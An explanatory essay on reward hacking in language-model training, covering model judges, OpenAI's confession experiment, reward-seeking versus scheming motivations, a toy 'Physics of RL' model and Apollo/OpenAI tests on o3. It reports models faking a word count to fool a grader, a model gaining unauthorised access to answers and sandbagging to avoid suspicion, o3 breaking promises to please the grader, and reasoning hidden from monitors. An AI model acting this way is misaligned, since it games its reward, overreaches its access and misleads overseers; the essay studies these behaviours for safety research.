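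The narrow bands also give less protection when every response in a group passes. The rewards then range from 0.95 to 1.05, and standard GRPO would scale these small differences up to full-sized advantages, which means the judge's scores would determine the whole update on easy problems. HERO's experiments measured accuracy on maths, so they don't show whether this made the models more eager to please.

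Adding a model judge can also make a rule-based check worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a rule-based check, alone or combined with one of two model judges. Adding one judge gave better results than the rule alone, mainly because it recognised more right answers. With the other judge, the reward had moved far from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers by step 400, a sign that the model was exploiting the judge. That run ended with much lower accuracy than the rule-only run.

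### Paying a model to confess

A developer can reward the model for reporting its own hacks instead of trying to catch every one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a further message prompting it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty alone. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a hack.

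In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but wrote "(12)" after one that had 11. OpenAI describes this as a trick to fool the grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that it hid is higher. If it had broken its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have hidden about 9% of its violations.

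OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. But its confessions grew more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly every violation. OpenAI suggests that giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept. If so, even a judge too weak to grade the work may be able to grade a report on it. OpenAI calls the study a proof of concept because it used relatively little computation and data. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

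An honest confession isn't evidence of an honest motivation. Redwood Research points out that a confession has its own reward, so it counts as a separate episode from the work it describes. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode loses no reward by admitting what it did in the last one. A task-seeker would also confess, because the developers asked it to. A model that wanted to protect its influence after training would have a reason to hide a serious violation, because developers might retrain it if they found out. So confessions are most useful for finding out what a model did, but may be least reliable for the models that developers would worry about most.

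### Good imitations

The judge in any of these schemes sees the response, and sometimes the model's reasoning or confession, but not the motivation that produced them. Like an audit, it can't distinguish between two models that write the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training in general can't penalise a reward-seeker's motivation if the model correctly anticipates what the grader prefers.

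Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the right answers for a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A judge that looked for hacks only among perfect scores would have missed this one.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of the actions it aims at the grader. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3, the models reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the models took such an action without mentioning the grader in their written reasoning. Training against the reasoning could make this more common, because a model can earn the higher score by taking the same action and leaving out the incriminating thought.

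Better judging is still useful. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that models that aim to score well will try only where someone might check the work, which is a serious problem for tasks like safety research. A judge that can check more of the work forces such a model to do more of it properly, but doesn't change why the model does it.

### Which motivations the sum favours

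A judge that can't see motivations can still favour one over another by giving their responses different scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* works through an example in which a reward model's score is added to the reward for passing tests. Under this combined reward, wanting only the correct tests to pass isn't the "fittest" motivation, meaning the one that training selects for most strongly.

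In a made-up coding task, one of the ten tests expects a wrong output. The reward is the share of tests passed plus a judge's score between 0 and 1. The judge gives 0.8 to a plain report and 0.9 to one that also praises the user's plan, and it doesn't detect code that handles the wrong test as a special case.

| Motivation | Tests | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the correct tests to pass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
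| Wants every test to pass | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Wants to please the judge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wants every test to pass and the judge to be pleased | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wants a high reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wants long-term power, and seeks reward to get it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The intended motivation earns the least reward. If selection acts on whole motivations and the KL weight is 0.04, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds against the intended motivation by about 150.

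Suppose the judge learns to detect the special case and subtracts 0.3 when it does. Passing the wrong test then adds 0.1 but loses 0.3, which lowers the total reward by 0.2. A model with the intended motivation still earns 1.7, which now beats the 1.5 earned by a model that wants to pass every test. But a model that leaves the wrong test failing and praises the user earns 1.8, because the judge still rewards the praise. The intended motivation would tie for the highest reward only if the developers removed both the reward for exploiting the tests and the reward for praise.

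The last three rows of the table tie for first place, and they correspond to three families of motivation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defines them by how each relates to having influence on the model's behaviour after training:

- A fitness-seeker wants that influence for its own sake, or wants something that leads closely to it, such as reward. The reward-seeker belongs to this family.
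- A schemer wants something that the influence would make possible, such as long-term power, and performs well in training to get there.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrow motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together. The essay's examples of its parts are hardcoding test cases and saying flattering things to the user.

A kludge that hardcodes tests, a capable reward-seeker and a schemer all earn the same reward in training, but they may behave very differently afterwards. The kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from those in its training. The reward-seeker might look for new ways to get a high score, and the schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it.

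Redwood Research proposes what it calls an honest test to reveal one of these differences. Developers would offer the model full control over its own training in an isolated container, and tell it truthfully what they were doing. A model that cared only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decided not to release the model. A schemer should decline the offer. But the model may not believe the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to nearly any mention of reward with long speculation about the test's real purpose. The speculation included guesses about what the testers wanted the model to think they wanted, and reasoning like this can fit almost any interpretation.

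### How many kinds of score

A kludge needs a separate motive for each way of earning reward. If training uses only a test suite and one reward model whose scoring criteria never change, two narrow motives may be enough. One is to make the tests pass, and the other is to write responses with the qualities that score well with that reward model. Neither requires the trained model to think about the scoring process. A reward-seeker would reach the same response, but would first have to work out what earns a high score on each prompt.

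A kludge becomes harder to build as the scoring becomes more varied. In the coding example, the model had to drop one of its habits once the judge could spot special cases. If some judges read the code and others don't, the model also needs a rule for telling them apart. A reward-seeker only needs to learn what each scorer rewards. For this reason, Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to adapt to new rewards after very few examples.

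*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy mathematical model, tries to work out when this advantage is decisive. It sorts a model's attempts into those where the model reasons about getting reward and those where it doesn't. Let z be the probability of the first kind. The reward-seeking skill, S, is the average reward when the model reasons this way. The local skill, L, is the average reward when it relies on habits suited to the task. The average reward in one environment, meaning one type of task and its scoring, is therefore

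z × S + (1 − z) × L

The toy model lets training change all three quantities. Following the gradient of the average reward, the log odds of each one change at these rates:

reward-seeking: z(1 − z) × (S − L)

reward-seeking skill: z × S(1 − S)

local skill: (1 − z) × L(1 − L)

Each rate is also multiplied by a constant called a learnability, which sets how easily that quantity improves. The model gets better at whichever approach it uses more, because it gets more practice.

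Suppose reward-seeking works better at first, with S at 0.6 and L at 0.4, but the model reasons about reward in only 1% of attempts. With equal learnabilities, the log odds of local skill grow about 120 times as fast as those of reward-seeking. By the time local skill has caught up, the odds of reward-seeking have risen by less than 1%. So in a single environment, local skill can overtake a rare way of thinking that works better at first.

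Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 such environments. Local skills help only in the environment where the model learned them, while reasoning about reward carries over fully to all the others. Each attempt that reinforces reward-seeking now counts 1,000 times. At the start, the log odds of reward-seeking therefore grow about eight times as fast as those of local skills, and the gap widens until reward-seeking dominates, long before local skills can match it.

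The essay defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which the trained model's average rate of reward-seeking exceeds a chosen threshold. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the higher the critical diversity. In the essay's simulations, which covered up to 10,000 environments, this relationship was nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. This means that each time reward-seeking becomes ten times rarer, the number of environments needed is multiplied by a roughly constant factor. The simulations were adjusted to put different cases on a common scale, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful.

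The simulations with varied environments assume that reward-seeking gives an average advantage in skill and that it transfers at least as well as local skill. Nobody has established either for a real training run. The toy model also treats reward-seeking as all or nothing, adds up transfer between environments in a simple way, and assumes that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. The essay calls this last assumption probably unrealistic and suggests that correcting it would make reward-seeking more likely. Adding the missing penalties for long responses would have the opposite effect, since reasoning about the scorer makes responses longer. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in small, purpose-built models.

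Counting environments can also exaggerate the variety that matters. A thousand programming tasks may need different skills, but if tests score all of them, the motive "make the tests pass" transfers across them as easily as reward-seeking does. On this reasoning, adding programming tasks would do little to favour reward-seeking, and adding new kinds of scorer would do more.

Changing the grading criteria during training, as Motwani and colleagues did, can keep a model from exploiting one judge's weaknesses. But frequent changes also reward a model for looking for the current criterion and adapting to it. Writing a separate rubric for each prompt might also reward this. If the toy model is right, varied judging would reduce fixed habits of flattery but make deliberate score-seeking more likely.

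### Signs of reward-seeking in a large run

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this kind of change in versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. To find out whether a version acted on what it believed the grader would reward, they fine-tuned two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

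| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward finishing | When the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader over the leadership in both cases, by a margin of 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

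This is better evidence than the models' own statements, because the researchers changed a belief and measured the effect on behaviour. The result fits the prediction that training can strengthen reward-seeking. But they didn't vary the number of environments or scorers, so the result doesn't show that variety was the cause. Their definition also deliberately covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for some other purpose, so the result can't be used to tell a reward-seeker from a schemer.

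OpenAI found a related trend in o3 and newer models. During training aimed at capabilities, the models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming. This happened in alignment tests, capability tests and games. The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes the same researchers as saying that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over this period. A model can think about a grader without acting against its developers, but in the promise experiment the late version did act against them.

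### What fitness leaves undecided

When several motivations earn the maximum reward, other factors decide which one a model ends up with. Redwood Research calls these factors "implicit priors". A single goal that applies to every task has an advantage over a kludge of narrower motivations, because training reinforces it in more situations. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers. But a schemer also has to reason that reward is a means to some other goal. If that extra reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, it may fade, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

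The starting model may matter even more than these general tendencies. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a toy model in which the solution learned can depend on which strategies are tried first, because strategies that succeed early get more practice. The starting model matters in a similar way in *Physics of RL*, where the critical diversity depends on how often the model already reasons about reward. So two developers could use the same tests, judges and weights and still end up with models that have different motivations, if they started from different models. Changing the starting model through earlier training may therefore be a better option than adjusting the sum.

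*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that reflection, which the selection model leaves out, might be the dominant cause of a model's motivations. The essay compares this to human culture. Evolution selected for some basic human drives, but much of what people want now comes from ideas they picked up from each other. Models with better memory and more ways to communicate could change in a similar way after training ends.

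Redwood Research gives two reasons to think that a desire for reward wouldn't survive much reflection. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to preserve that goal for later ones, so even a weak long-term goal might gradually replace it. "Reward" may also stop making sense as a guide when a model does open-ended work that nobody scores. The change might start in a single conversation and spread to others through shared memory. Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as an example of how an odd trait can spread. So a developer who correctly identified a model's motivation at the end of training could still be wrong about it a few months later.
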